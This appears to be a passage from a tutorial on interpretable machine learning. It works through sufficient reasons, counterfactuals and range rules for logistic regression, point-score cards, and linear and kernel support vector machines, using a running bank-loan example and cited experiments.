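| Income | 60 | 0 | 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 |
| Years in the job | 4 | 0 | 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 |

The losses add up to 7.8. The score is 1.0 above the cut-off, so the explanation has to rule out 6.8 of this. Fixing debt rules out 4.0, and fixing income as well brings the total to 7.0, which is enough. The applicant's debt and income therefore settle the decision. Even with no time in the job, the score would be −1.8 + 3.0 − 1.0 = 0.2, and the bank would still approve.

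Years has the largest coefficient of the three features, but it is the only one the explanation leaves out, because this applicant's value for it can fall by at most 4 years.

More income or less debt can only raise the score, so the guarantee also covers anyone with an income of at least 60 and a debt of at most 10. The next section shows how to widen these ranges using the spare 0.2.

Taking the largest losses first gives a smallest sufficient reason because no set of *k* features can rule out more than the *k* features with the largest losses. If those are not enough, no other set of *k* features is enough either. The method stops at the first *k* that works, so no smaller set can work. For the applicant, the largest single loss is 4.0, so one feature is never enough. The other two pairs rule out only 4.8 and 3.8, so debt and income are also the only irreducible reason.

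Marques-Silva and colleagues note that the task looks like the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items of different weights and values and is hard in general. The task is easy here because each feature adds one to the length of the explanation, however much loss it rules out. If the bank preferred features that applicants understand well and gave each feature its own penalty, this would be a true knapsack problem, and taking the largest losses first could give the wrong answer.

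Nearly all the computing time goes into sorting the losses, which takes roughly *n* log *n* steps for *n* features. In the paper's experiments, which used naive Bayes classifiers, finding one reason never took more than a few tens of microseconds. These classifiers multiply one probability per feature, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the same method applies. For a feature with categories, the loss is the weight of the person's category minus the lowest weight of any category.

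The domain and the treatment of ties can change the answer. If the bank accepted applications only from people with debts of up to 20, the largest loss for debt would be 1.0. Income and years together would then also be a sufficient reason, provided that a score of 0 counts as approval, because the score at a debt of 20 would be exactly 0. The classifiers in the paper approve only scores above 0, so for them income and years would not be enough.

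With more features there are usually many irreducible reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed them for 94,174 predictions on 37 data sets, stopping at a million for any one prediction, and found an average of 29,207.5 per prediction. Listing them took only 0.23 seconds per prediction on average, but 29,000 explanations are too many for a person to read. The smallest one is a natural choice, although several may be equally small.

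The same losses give the counterfactual that changes the fewest features. To get this applicant rejected, the score has to fall by more than 1.0. Changing debt or income alone can do this, for example if debt rises to 21 or income falls to 39. Changing years alone is not enough, because that lowers the score by at most 0.8. If no single feature were enough, we would combine the features with the largest losses until those losses added up to more than 1.0.

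### Why the same task is hard for trees

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used tasks like these to compare types of model. For a given question, they call one type more interpretable than another if answering the question takes fundamentally less computation in the worst case. In the table, "easy" means some method can answer the question in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no such method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

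| Question about one prediction, with yes/no features | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest features whose change flips the class? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| With these values fixed, how many inputs get approved? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

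The third row is surprising because trees are usually considered more readable than linear models. The difference comes from how features combine. In a linear model, fixing debt rules out a loss of 4.0 whatever else we fix, so we can rank the features once and work down the list. In a tree, several features may block the same path to the other class, so how much a feature adds depends on which ones we have already chosen, and the feature that blocks the most paths can be the wrong one to start with. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree is hard. They build trees in which finding it would also solve a network problem already known to be hard, that of finding the fewest points from which arrows lead to all the others.

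This result concerns only the smallest reason. As the previous section showed, a computer can find an irreducible reason for a tree with a few quick searches, and in a small tree it can find the smallest reason by trying every set of features. The disadvantage therefore matters in practice only for large trees, where an irreducible reason may be longer than necessary.

A sufficient reason can also be easy to find but long. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* describes a model with 1,000 yes/no features, one with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of 1, and a cut-off of 1,250. For a person who answers "yes" to everything, the smallest sufficient reason that guarantees the class has 251 features, the heavy one and any 250 others. Yet if we fix only the heavy feature and choose the other answers at random, the class stays the same with a probability of at least 0.999999.

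Relaxing the guarantee leads to the last row of the table, because calculating the exact probability means counting approved inputs, which is hard for linear models. The paper instead estimates the probability from random samples and accepts a guarantee close to the one requested. A bank customer who asks for a reason that holds in 95% of cases would hardly mind one that holds in 94.9997%. With that tolerance, the smallest reason is again easy to find for linear models, while for trees even a rough approximation is hard. The calculation treats every combination of answers as equally likely, so the probabilities don't measure what share of real applicants the reason covers.

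For explanations of the whole model, the order reverses. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that the smallest set of features that determines the prediction for every possible input is easy to find for trees and hard to find for linear models. To show that a feature matters for at least one input, we have to find values of the other features that bring the score close enough to the cut-off for this feature to change the prediction. With many unequal weights, this amounts to asking whether some of the weights add up to a particular total, which is a classic hard problem.

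The method for single predictions also works when a feature's effect is not a straight line. It only needs the worst value of each feature separately, so a curve can replace "coefficient × value". In an additive model, for instance, the score might rise with income up to 80 and then level off. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the smallest sufficient reason remains easy to find if each feature has a short list of possible values or if the curves are splines, smooth curves made of simple pieces. Finding it becomes hard if each curve is a neural network or a collection of boosted trees and the feature can take any value in a range, because then even the worst value of one feature is hard to find.

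### What this does to the usual ranking

The usual ranking for interpretability puts trees ahead of logistic regression. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022), for example, gives logistic regression "medium simulatability", meaning that a person can run the model by hand only with some effort, because they have to calculate the coefficients and put them in context. It rates support vector machines and random forests low.

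Experiments with people support this order. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each person tried to work out the output of a small tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, and then the output after a small change to the input. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

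| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 | 592 | 556 |
| Slightly changed input | 719 | 579 | 499 |
| Both | 594 | 425 | 337 |

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) reports a similar gap for explanations of an image classifier. Participants made correct predictions 74.7% of the time with a tree and 62.8% with logistic regression, and took about the same time with both.

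Part of the gap in the first experiment may come from the worksheet. Slack and colleagues asked people to multiply decimals, add them up, and then calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^−total) and compare the result with 0.5. As derived above, that last step is unnecessary because people only need to check whether the total is negative. They might have made fewer mistakes without it, although they would still have had to do the multiplications.

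These results are consistent with those of Barceló and colleagues because the two groups measured different work. The participants ran the model themselves, which takes a few comparisons with a tree but arithmetic with logistic regression. The complexity results concern the work a computer does to find a short reason for the reader. Barceló and colleagues say that they do not offer a definitive notion of interpretability, and their results describe the worst case. A bank that expects applicants to trace decisions on paper should still prefer a small tree. If its software writes the explanations, logistic regression has no disadvantage in finding them, and "your income of 60 and debt of 10 were enough, however long you have been in your job" is as readable as a rule from a tree.

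### The price of a complete set of rules

A bank might want to replace the whole weighted inequality with range rules, so that staff never have to add anything up. This can be impractical when many features have similar weights. Suppose the bank asks 15 yes/no questions and approves anyone with at least eight "yes" answers. The policy fits on one line as a weighted inequality, but a list of rules would need one rule for every possible group of eight questions, or 6,435 rules of eight conditions each.

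The list cannot be shorter. Some rule must cover each applicant with exactly eight "yes" answers, and that rule must require all eight. If it left one out, it would also cover an otherwise identical applicant who answered "no" to that question and should be rejected for having only seven "yes" answers. But a rule that requires these eight answers cannot cover anyone else with exactly eight, who must have answered "no" to at least one of them. Each of the 6,435 possible applicants with exactly eight "yes" answers therefore needs a separate rule.

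The same argument applies to trees, since the path to an approving leaf is a rule that covers only approved applicants. A tree for this policy therefore needs at least 6,435 approving leaves, and the same argument with "yes" and "no" swapped shows that it needs at least 6,435 rejecting leaves. A tree that asks the questions in order and stops at the eighth "yes" or the eighth "no" has exactly 6,435 of each. With 31 questions and a majority of 16, a tree needs about 300 million approving leaves.

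The list of rules can grow longest when the weights are equal. By Sperner's theorem, a result about sets that do not contain one another, a weighted inequality on 15 yes/no features never needs more than 6,435 rules. If one feature decides the outcome whatever the others are, a single rule is enough. A bank can try converting its model to rules and see how long the list becomes, but a model that spreads its weight evenly is unlikely to produce a short one.

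Under the majority policy, a single decision is still manageable to explain. Someone with 12 "yes" answers can get an explanation that lists eight of them. There are 495 such explanations, all equally short, and the bank has to pick one.

### Point-score cards

The 15-question policy is already easy to use if the bank leaves it as a sum, with one point for each "yes" and approval at eight points. This is a simple score card, which is a linear classifier with few features and small whole-number weights that a person can add up without a calculator. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts score cards among the easiest models to understand, and doctors commonly use them to estimate a patient's risk.

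The classic way to make a point-based scoring system is to fit a logistic regression, then scale and round its coefficients. In the loan model, 10 thousand of income adds 0.5 to the weighted sum, 10 thousand of debt subtracts 1.0, and 5 years in the job add 1.0. If one point stands for 0.5, the cut-off of 1.8 becomes 3.6 points, which we round up to 4.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Each full 10 thousand of income | +1 |
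| Each full 10 thousand of debt | −2 |
| Each full 5 years in the job | +2 |
| Approve at | 4 or more |

The applicant gets 6 points for income, loses 2 for debt and gets none for 4 years in the job. The total is 4, which is just enough. Debt could lower the total by another 8 points and income could lower it by 6, but years in the job couldn't lower it at all. The method of largest losses therefore picks debt and income again, and the applicant can now check that these two settle the decision by counting points.

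Rounding changes some decisions. Someone who earns 59, owes 10 and has 4 years in the job gets 3 points and a rejection, although the original score is 0.95. A new employee who earns 40 and owes 9 gets 4 points and an approval, although the original score is −0.7. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) likewise criticizes cards derived from regression because grouping the coefficients into points loses information and makes predictions less accurate. An explanation must refer to the model that made the decision, because a reason taken from the card may be false if the bank decides with the original score.

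Newer methods search for good whole-number weights instead of rounding afterwards. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) lists RiskSLIM, which solves an exact optimisation problem, and FasterRisk, which finds approximate solutions for larger data sets. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) restricts the weights to a small range, such as −5 to 5, and lets the designer decide in advance whether a feature can add or subtract points, so a bank could ensure that more debt never earns points. This search is harder than ordinary regression because the method has to choose the features and their whole-number weights together.

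Small whole-number weights also remove the one disadvantage of linear models in the table of easy and hard questions, because Barceló and colleagues show that they make counting approved inputs feasible. A computer can go through the features one at a time and keep track of how many combinations lead to each possible total. For a score card with yes/no items, the bank can therefore fix a few answers and calculate exactly what share of the remaining combinations would lead to approval.

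A short card also makes objectionable items easy to find. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) trains one on credit-card default data and notes that its readable form helps people detect discrimination. If the card added points for being married or subtracted them for being young, any reader would see the item and how many points it carried. But the card would not reveal whether a permitted item, such as years in the job, is partly a proxy for age.

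## Linear support vector machines: turn the weighted sum into ranges

A linear support vector machine uses the same kind of weighted inequality as logistic regression, so if the weights are the same, the method of largest losses gives the same reason for the applicant's approval: an income of 60 and a debt of 10. We can turn these exact values into ranges, but only if we widen them together.

### The widest gap between two classes

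Suppose a flat surface separates the bank's past borrowers who repaid from those who did not. Usually many such surfaces exist. In 1995, Cortes and Vapnik defined the optimal one as the surface with the largest margin, which is the gap between the two classes. The support vectors, a small part of the training data, lie on the edges of this gap and alone determine it. If the bank deleted any other borrower and retrained the machine, the surface would not move.

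Write w for the list of weights, b for the intercept, and yᵢ for the outcome of past borrower i, with +1 for repayment and −1 for default. The machine scales its score so that the nearest borrowers on each side score +1 and −1. The gap is then 2 / ‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Widening the gap therefore means shrinking the weights:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every past borrower i.

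Real borrowers rarely separate so neatly. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, the soft margin, which lets borrower i fall short of the requirement by ξᵢ and adds C × (the sum of the ξᵢ) to the quantity being minimised. A large C makes the machine fit the training examples closely, while a small C allows more errors in return for a wider gap.

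After training, the support vectors reduce to one weight per feature, and the machine approves anyone whose weighted sum is at least zero. For comparison, suppose that training produces the score from the previous section:

−1.8 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years.

In practice, the two training methods would give somewhat different weights on the same data, because logistic regression takes every borrower into account, including those far from the boundary.

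The applicant again scores 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% probability of repayment in logistic regression but here puts the applicant exactly on the edge of the gap. The *SVC* documentation page for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, explains that the score is proportional to the distance from the boundary, and that dividing it by ‖w‖ gives the exact distance. Training does not tie a score of 1.0 to any particular share of people who repay. We therefore cannot put the score through the logistic curve and call the result a probability, or say that another 14 thousand of income doubles the odds.

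Scikit-learn's user guide *Support Vector Machines* lists the lack of direct probability estimates among the method's disadvantages. Software can fit a second model that converts scores into probabilities, but the guide warns that scikit-learn's built-in option may give probabilities that are inconsistent with the predicted class. The bank could approve someone and also report a repayment probability below 50%. Scikit-learn 1.9 deprecates this option in favour of a separate calibration step. An explanation of the approval should use the score, because the score decided it.

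The weights alone are no better a guide to single decisions than in logistic regression. Rocha Filho and colleagues trained a linear machine to separate one species of iris from two others, using four flower measurements. The second measurement, which had a weight of −1.42, appeared in the sufficient reasons for 49 of the 50 flowers of the first species but for only 28 of the 100 others. The weight was the same for all 150 flowers, so it could not show which flowers the measurement mattered for.

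### Why separate thresholds do not make a rule

The applicant's score is 1.0 above the cut-off, so income alone can fall from 60 to 40, or debt alone can rise from 10 to 20, before the score reaches the cut-off. As the first section showed, thresholds found one at a time may fail when combined.

Here the combined rule, "income at least 40 and debt at most 20", is false. Someone who earns 40, owes 20 and has 4 years in the job scores

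−1.8 + 2.0 − 2.0 + 0.8 = −1.0,

and the bank rejects them. Each threshold uses up the whole surplus of 1.0, so together they spend it twice.

The thresholds also assume 4 years in the job, but the rule does not mention years, so it would cover new employees too. For example, someone who earns 40, owes 10 and has just started a job scores −0.8. A rule that leaves out years has to hold for 0 years, the worst case. At 0 years, the applicant's income and debt give a score of 0.2, so widening the ranges can lower the score by at most 0.2 in total.

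| How the 0.2 is spent | Resulting rule for approval |
|---|---|
| All on income | Income at least 56, debt at most 10 |
| All on debt | Income at least 60, debt at most 12 |
| Half on each | Income at least 58, debt at most 11 |

All three rules are valid for any number of years in the job. To check one, we only need to calculate the score at its worst corner, where income is lowest, debt is highest and years are 0. Here every corner scores exactly 0, which counts as approval. The corners all lie on the line

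income = 36 + 2 × debt,

so each extra thousand of permitted debt raises the lowest permitted income by two thousand.

### The trade-off that a range rule cannot express

Someone who earns 80, owes 20 and has just started a job scores 0.2, and the bank approves them. None of the three rules covers this person, because their debt is too high for all three. Changing the limits would not help, because a range rule that covered both this person and the original applicant would also have to cover someone with the lower income of 60, the higher debt of 20 and no time in the job, who scores −0.8.

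On a plot of income against debt, the people whom the bank approves regardless of their years in the job fill a triangle. A range rule corresponds to a rectangle inside this triangle and can cover at most half of the triangle's area. The largest rectangle is "income at least 68 and debt at most 16", but it leaves out the applicant whose approval we wanted to explain. The best rule that includes the applicant is "income at least 60 and debt at most 12", which covers 47% of the triangle.

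Several rules can cover more, like steps under a slope. For example, the bank could use the following list:

- Debt at most 10 and income at least 56.
- Debt at most 20 and income at least 76.
- Debt at most 30 and income at least 96.

Together these cover 70% of the triangle, including the person who earns 80 and owes 20. Narrower steps would cover more but make the list longer. If the bank records income and debt in whole thousands, a complete list needs 33 rules, one for each debt from 0 to 32. The inequality "income − 2 × debt is at least 36" covers the same people in one line. A range rule therefore explains one approval well, but it is a poor replacement for the policy.

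### The general procedure

With more features, we can't find the limits by looking at a triangle. The following procedure works for any linear machine.

1. Write down the domain of every feature. If the machine was trained on rescaled features, use the same scale.
2. Find an irreducible sufficient reason as before, by freeing one feature at a time and fixing it again if the guarantee fails.
3. Take one feature from the reason. Find the nearest higher value at which some permitted input gets the other class, and set the upper limit just below it. Find the lower limit in the same way.
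4. Move to the next feature in the reason and repeat step 3, letting the features already widened take any value in their new ranges.
5. Convert the limits back to the original units and round them inwards, so that the rule becomes slightly narrower, never wider.

Rocha Filho and colleagues carry out step 2 with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear inequalities. The domains, the fixed values and the condition "score below zero" are all linear, so a solver can quickly find an input that breaks the guarantee or prove that none exists. The solver does this once for each feature.

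A plain linear machine doesn't need a solver, because the worst value of each free feature is always at one end of its domain. The largest-losses method is faster than linear programming and finds a smallest reason, while linear programming guarantees only an irreducible one. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* measured the difference on linear models that could also return no decision. One model distinguished handwritten threes from eights using 784 pixels. For the images it classified, the reasons from linear programming averaged 361 pixels and took 68 seconds each to compute, while those from an adapted largest-losses method averaged 253 pixels and took 0.02 seconds. Linear programming is still useful when the features constrain one another. For instance, if the bank also recorded age, years in the job could not exceed it, so the worst values of the two features might be impossible together.

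For step 3, *Delivering Inflated Explanations* raises or lowers a limit by a small fixed amount, checks the guarantee, and stops at the last value that passes. Its example is a student whose final mark is the higher of a project mark and a weighted average of quiz, exam and homework. The student's marks of 5 in the quiz and 8 in the project are sufficient for a B, the grade the student gets. With steps of 0.2, the rule becomes "quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and project mark from 7 to 8.8". The true upper limits are just under 6.67 and 9, so the steps lose a little of each range. Smaller steps would lose less but require more checks. The paper suggests binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the limit.

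*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* avoids the steps. Its method, Onestep, is the search described in the first section, in which a solver finds each limit in a single calculation. For a linear machine, the distance a feature can move is the spare score divided by the feature's weight. In the loan example, income can fall by 0.2 / 0.05 = 4.

Onestep widens the first feature's range as far as possible, which can leave no room to widen the others. Starting with income gives "income at least 56 and debt at most 10", with the debt limit unchanged. Starting with debt gives "income at least 60 and debt at most 12". The order of the features can therefore change the rule even when the reason stays the same.

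The paper's other method, Twostep, shares the room more evenly. It first gives each feature only a fraction of the extension available to it, and then goes through the features again to use up what remains. In the loan example, with a fraction of one half and income first, the calculation goes as follows:

- Income could fall to 56, so the first pass lowers its limit to 58.
- With income at 58 or more, debt could rise to 11, so the first pass raises its limit to 10.5.
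- In the second pass, income can fall further, to 57. This uses up the spare score, so debt stays at 10.5.

The final rule is "income at least 57 and debt at most 10.5".

In the paper's example of one flower from the iris data, Onestep widened the range for sepal width first. The upper limits for petal length and petal width then could not rise above the flower's own values, 1.40 and 0.30. Twostep set a narrower range for sepal width and raised the other two limits to 1.73 and 0.38, so its rule covered 13 flowers instead of 8.

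Starting from an irreducible reason saves time but does not always give the broadest rule. Suppose we keep all three of the applicant's values and widen debt first. With income at 60 and 4 years in the job, debt can rise to 20, and the rule becomes "income at least 60, debt at most 20 and at least 4 years in the job". This rule has an extra condition but covers 12.8% of all possible inputs, compared with 9.6% for "income at least 60 and debt at most 12". The years condition is unnecessary at the applicant's exact values but necessary once debt can rise to 20. The bank has to choose between a shorter rule and one with greater coverage.

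### How many cases the rules cover

The same paper tested Onestep and Twostep on 12 data sets with 4 to 34 features. For each data set, it trained a linear support vector machine and a small neural network on a quarter of the cases, then explained their predictions for the rest. It counted how many cases in the data satisfied each rule. The table shows the average counts for the support vector machine on eight of the data sets, with the best of three settings for Twostep.

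| Data set | Features | Cases | Covered by a Onestep rule | Covered by a Twostep rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 4 | 748 | 519.92 | 521.02 |
| Iris | 4 | 150 | 30.41 | 35.56 |
| Banknote Authentication | 4 | 1,372 | 36.03 | 51.00 |
| Vertebral Column | 6 | 310 | 27.51 | 27.89 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 768 | 12.07 | 15.52 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
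| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

A typical rule for Blood Transfusion applies to about 70% of the cases. For Breast Cancer, the average of 1.04 means that most rules cover only the case they explain. These rules are correct, but they don't help explain other patients.

The number of features explains much of this decline. A case must satisfy every condition in a rule, so if each condition admitted half the cases independently, ten conditions would admit about one in a thousand. Extra conditions also share the same spare score, which makes each range narrower. But the number of features is not the only cause. Banknote Authentication has four features, like Blood Transfusion, yet its Onestep rules cover less than 3% of the cases.

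A particular person can still get a good explanation when average coverage is low. One patient in the Pima data had a glucose reading of 194 and a body mass index of 35.9, and the machine predicted diabetes. Onestep produced a rule with only two conditions. Rounded inwards, they are a glucose reading of at least 189 and a body mass index of at least 35.7, each up to the highest value in the data. The patient's age, insulin level and four other measurements could take any value in their domains without changing the prediction.

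Twostep helped the linear machine most on Banknote Authentication, where it raised average coverage by 42%. On a data set about students' knowledge, it lowered the average by up to 1.4%. The gain of up to 72.60% reported in the paper's abstract comes from the neural network on the Glass data, where the average rose from 1.46 cases to 2.52. For linear machines, Twostep never took more than 0.15 seconds on average, so a bank can run both methods and keep the broader rule.

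### The nearest counterfactual

The weights also give the nearest counterfactual directly. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, which means changing each feature in proportion to its weight. For a person x with score s, the nearest point on the boundary is

x − (s / ‖w‖²) × w.

For the loan score, ‖w‖² = 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.0525, and 1.0 / 0.0525 is about 19.05. Income therefore falls by 19.05 × 0.05 = 0.95, debt rises by 1.90 and years fall by 3.81. The applicant reaches the boundary at an income of 59.05, a debt of 11.90 and 0.19 years in the job. A score of 0 counts as approval, so any further step in the same direction leads to rejection.

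This result depends on treating one year in the job as equal to one thousand of income. If the bank counted months instead of years, the decisions would stay the same but the nearest point would move.

| Units used to measure distance | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands and years | 59.05 | 11.90 | 0.19 |
| Thousands and months | 56.09 | 17.83 | 3.89 |
| Each feature as a share of its domain | 52.42 | 13.79 | 2.79 |

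All three points lie on the same boundary. With years as the unit, almost all of the change is a loss of time in the job. With months as the unit, time in the job hardly changes and debt rises by nearly 8 thousand. The bank therefore has to decide how large a change in one feature is equivalent to a given change in another, and it should state this choice with the counterfactual. Dividing by the width of the domain removes the units, but a wider debt domain makes each thousand of debt count for less.

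The formula also gives every rejected person advice in the same proportions. For each extra thousand of income, they should pay off two thousand of debt and stay four more years in the job. Someone who earns 40, owes 20 and has 4 years in the job scores −1.0, and the nearest boundary point has an income of 40.95, a debt of 18.10 and 7.81 years. Reaching it means waiting almost four years, which is not the easiest route for most people. It would be more useful to list the single changes that lead to approval, so that the person can choose the one that suits them: earning 20 more, paying off 10, or staying 5 more years.

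If the formula gives a feature an impossible value, such as a negative number of years, that feature must stop at the limit of its domain and the other features must make up the rest of the change.

### When the machine may decline to decide

Applicants near the boundary are the hardest to classify. The machine can refer them to a person instead of deciding, which researchers call a reject option. The term is confusing for a bank, because these applicants have not been turned down. Referring them requires two thresholds. For example, the machine might approve applicants who score 0.5 or above, reject those who score −0.5 or below, and refer everyone in between.

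Rocha Filho and colleagues chose the thresholds that minimised the error rate on decided cases plus 0.24 times the share of cases referred. On the Pima data, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 92.2%, but only because the machine referred about 60% of the test cases instead of deciding them. On Breast Cancer, it referred 4% and accuracy rose from 97.7% to 98.8%.

Referrals can also lengthen the reasons for clear decisions. Our applicant's score of 1.0 still leads to approval, but a sufficient reason must now keep the score at 0.5 or above. Income and debt guarantee a score of only 0.2, because years may fall to 0. The bank must therefore add years to the reason.

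Explaining a referral is harder because the score must stay above one threshold and below the other. Suppose someone earns 46, owes 10 and has 4 years in the job, which gives a score of 0.3. The thresholds are only 1.0 apart. Across their domains, income and debt can each move the score by 5.0 and years can move it by 4.0, so the reason has to include all three features. The bank can still give a readable range for one feature, such as "with a debt of 10 and 4 years in the job, we refer incomes above 30 and below 50".

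Choosing the features with the largest losses does not work for referrals, because the feature that best stops the score from falling might not be the one that best stops it from rising. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* uses integer programming to choose the fewest features that keep both the lowest and highest possible scores between the thresholds. This problem is hard in the worst case, but the average time never exceeded 0.17 seconds on any of the paper's ten data sets, even with 784 pixels.

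On seven of the ten data sets, the reasons for referrals were longer than those for decisions. On Pima, where the thresholds were only 0.08 apart, every referral needed all eight features, while a decision needed 4.2 on average. On a data set of spam e-mails with 57 features, the averages were 44 for referrals and 28 for decisions. A person who takes over a referred case may therefore get little help from a sufficient reason and learn more from the score and its distance to each threshold.

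## Kernel support vector machines: approximate a curved boundary with rules

A kernel support vector machine compares the applicant with past borrowers and adds up the similarities, rather than giving income and debt their own weights. This usually produces a curved boundary. A range rule can describe part of the region inside the boundary, but it is much harder to guarantee than for the linear machine, and most published methods produce only approximate rules.

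### Weights for past borrowers instead of features

The machine approves an applicant x if

α₁y₁K(u₁, x) + α₂y₂K(u₂, x) + … + b ≥ 0.

Each u is a support vector, a past borrower whom the machine has kept. The outcome y is +1 if that borrower repaid and −1 if they defaulted, α is the weight that training gave them, and b is a fixed offset. The kernel K measures how similar the borrower is to the applicant. In 2008, Martens, Huysmans and colleagues, in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, listed the usual kernels. The linear kernel multiplies the two people's values feature by feature and adds the products, so the formula collapses into one weight per feature. The Gaussian kernel is

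K(u, x) = exp(−γ × squared distance between u and x),

which is 1 for identical people and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. A larger γ makes it fall faster.

A kernel is a shortcut for creating new features and then drawing a flat boundary among them. Take a quadratic kernel, which squares the linear one. With two features,

(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)² = u₁²x₁² + 2u₁u₂x₁x₂ + u₂²x₂².

Whatever the support vectors are, the score is therefore a weighted sum of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², plus the offset. The boundary is flat when plotted against those three quantities, but usually curved when plotted against x₁ and x₂. Ten original features give 55 new ones, and the Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many, so we cannot list their weights. We can list the weight α for each past borrower, but a large α shows only that the borrower strongly affects the score, not whether their income or their debt made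 the difference.

### Two borrowers and an offset

Suppose the bank's machine uses only income and debt and has two support vectors. One borrower earned 70, owed nothing and repaid. The other earned 50, owed 40 and defaulted. Both have a weight of 1, γ is 0.001 and there is no offset. The machine then approves anyone who is at least as similar to the first borrower as to the second, which means at least as close. The boundary is the perpendicular bisector between the two, and the algebra gives

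income − 2 × debt ≥ 20,

the weighted inequality from the first section. So a Gaussian kernel can produce a perfectly straight boundary.

An offset bends the boundary. By symmetry, these two borrowers alone would not produce an offset, but machines with more support vectors usually have one. The table shows how an offset of −0.4 affects three people.

| Person | Similarity to the borrower who repaid | Similarity to the borrower who defaulted | Score without offset | Score with offset |
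|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 60, owes 10 (the applicant) | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Earns 100, owes nothing | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Earns 0, owes 50 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.47 |

The machine now rejects the person who earns 100 and owes nothing. Far from both borrowers, the similarities are close to zero and the score is about −0.4, so the approved region is a closed area around the borrower who repaid. The rule "income at least 60" therefore needs an upper limit, which it didn't need for the linear machine.

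### A circle and the largest rectangle inside it

The bank also screens card payments for fraud. It records how far the amount and the time of day differ from the customer's usual ones, with 0 for no difference. We train a machine with the quadratic kernel on three payments: an ordinary one at (0, 0) and fraudulent ones at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The resulting score is

1 − 2 × (x₁² + x₂²),

so the machine accepts every payment inside a circle of radius 0.71. The largest range rule that fits is a square, "both differences between −0.5 and 0.5", and it covers 64% of the circle. Two overlapping rectangles can cover 79% and three can cover 85%.

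With more features, the circle becomes a ball and a single range rule covers much less of it: 37% with three features, 11% with five and about 0.4% with ten. The rule describes a box whose corners touch the ball's surface, so it misses the parts of the ball that bulge out past the box's faces.

Rejections are easier to explain. If the amount differs by 1, the score is at most −1 whatever the time of day, so the amount alone is a sufficient reason for rejecting the payment. Explaining why the ordinary payment is accepted requires both features, because if either were left free, its difference could reach 1 and put the payment outside the circle.

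### Building boxes from support vectors

Because one box is rarely enough, researchers have tried to describe the whole machine with a list of rules. Martens and colleagues distinguish methods that use the machine's inner parts, which they call decompositional, from pedagogical ones, which use only its answers. Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, proposed an early decompositional method called SVM+Prototypes:

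1. Train the machine and split the training data by predicted class.
2. Find the centre of each class, called the prototype.
3. Find the support vector in that class farthest from the prototype, and use the two points to set the size of a box around the prototype.
4. Test the box. It fails if its prototype or one of its corners belongs to the other class, or if it contains a support vector from the other class.
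5. Turn each box that passes into a range rule. Divide the data in the failed boxes into more clusters and repeat.
6. After a set number of rounds, turn all the remaining boxes into rules, whether they pass or not.

The method can also produce ellipsoids, which fit curves better but give the reader a quadratic equation to check.

On 12 artificial data sets, the range rules needed one to six conditions, and their error rate was at most four percentage points above the machine's. On the iris data, averaged over 30 random splits, the machine misclassified 3% of test flowers and the range rules 4.7%. These figures measure accuracy, and fidelity could be quite different, since two models with the iris error rates could disagree on anywhere from 1.7% to 7.7% of flowers.

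The published iris rules can also conflict. A flower with sepals of 6.0 by 2.8 and petals of 5.0 by 1.5 satisfies both a rule that assigns it to the species versicolor and one that assigns it to virginica, so satisfying a rule does not guarantee that the flower belongs to the species it assigns. Martens and colleagues count such overlaps among the method's main drawbacks, along with gaps that no rule covers and the fact that every rule includes every feature.

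Testing a box's corners cannot guarantee that the machine makes the same decision everywhere inside it. If the loan machine's offset were +0.4, it would approve everyone except people near the borrower who defaulted. All four corners of the full domain would then pass, although the box contains a patch of rejections. The search for stray support vectors would catch this case, but it checks only the support vectors, not the space between them. Testing every corner is also impractical with many features, since a box with 50 features has about 10¹⁵ corners.

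Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019), in *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, adapted the idea to one-class machines, which learn without labels to separate ordinary cases from outliers. They keep only rules that contain no data point from the other class, and call this 100% precision. In standard classification, the number of rules can grow until nobody can follow them. They expect boxes to work better for one-class machines because the rules need to describe only the ordinary cases, which tend to lie close together. They measure precision only on points in the data, so the machine can still assign an unseen case inside a box to the other class.

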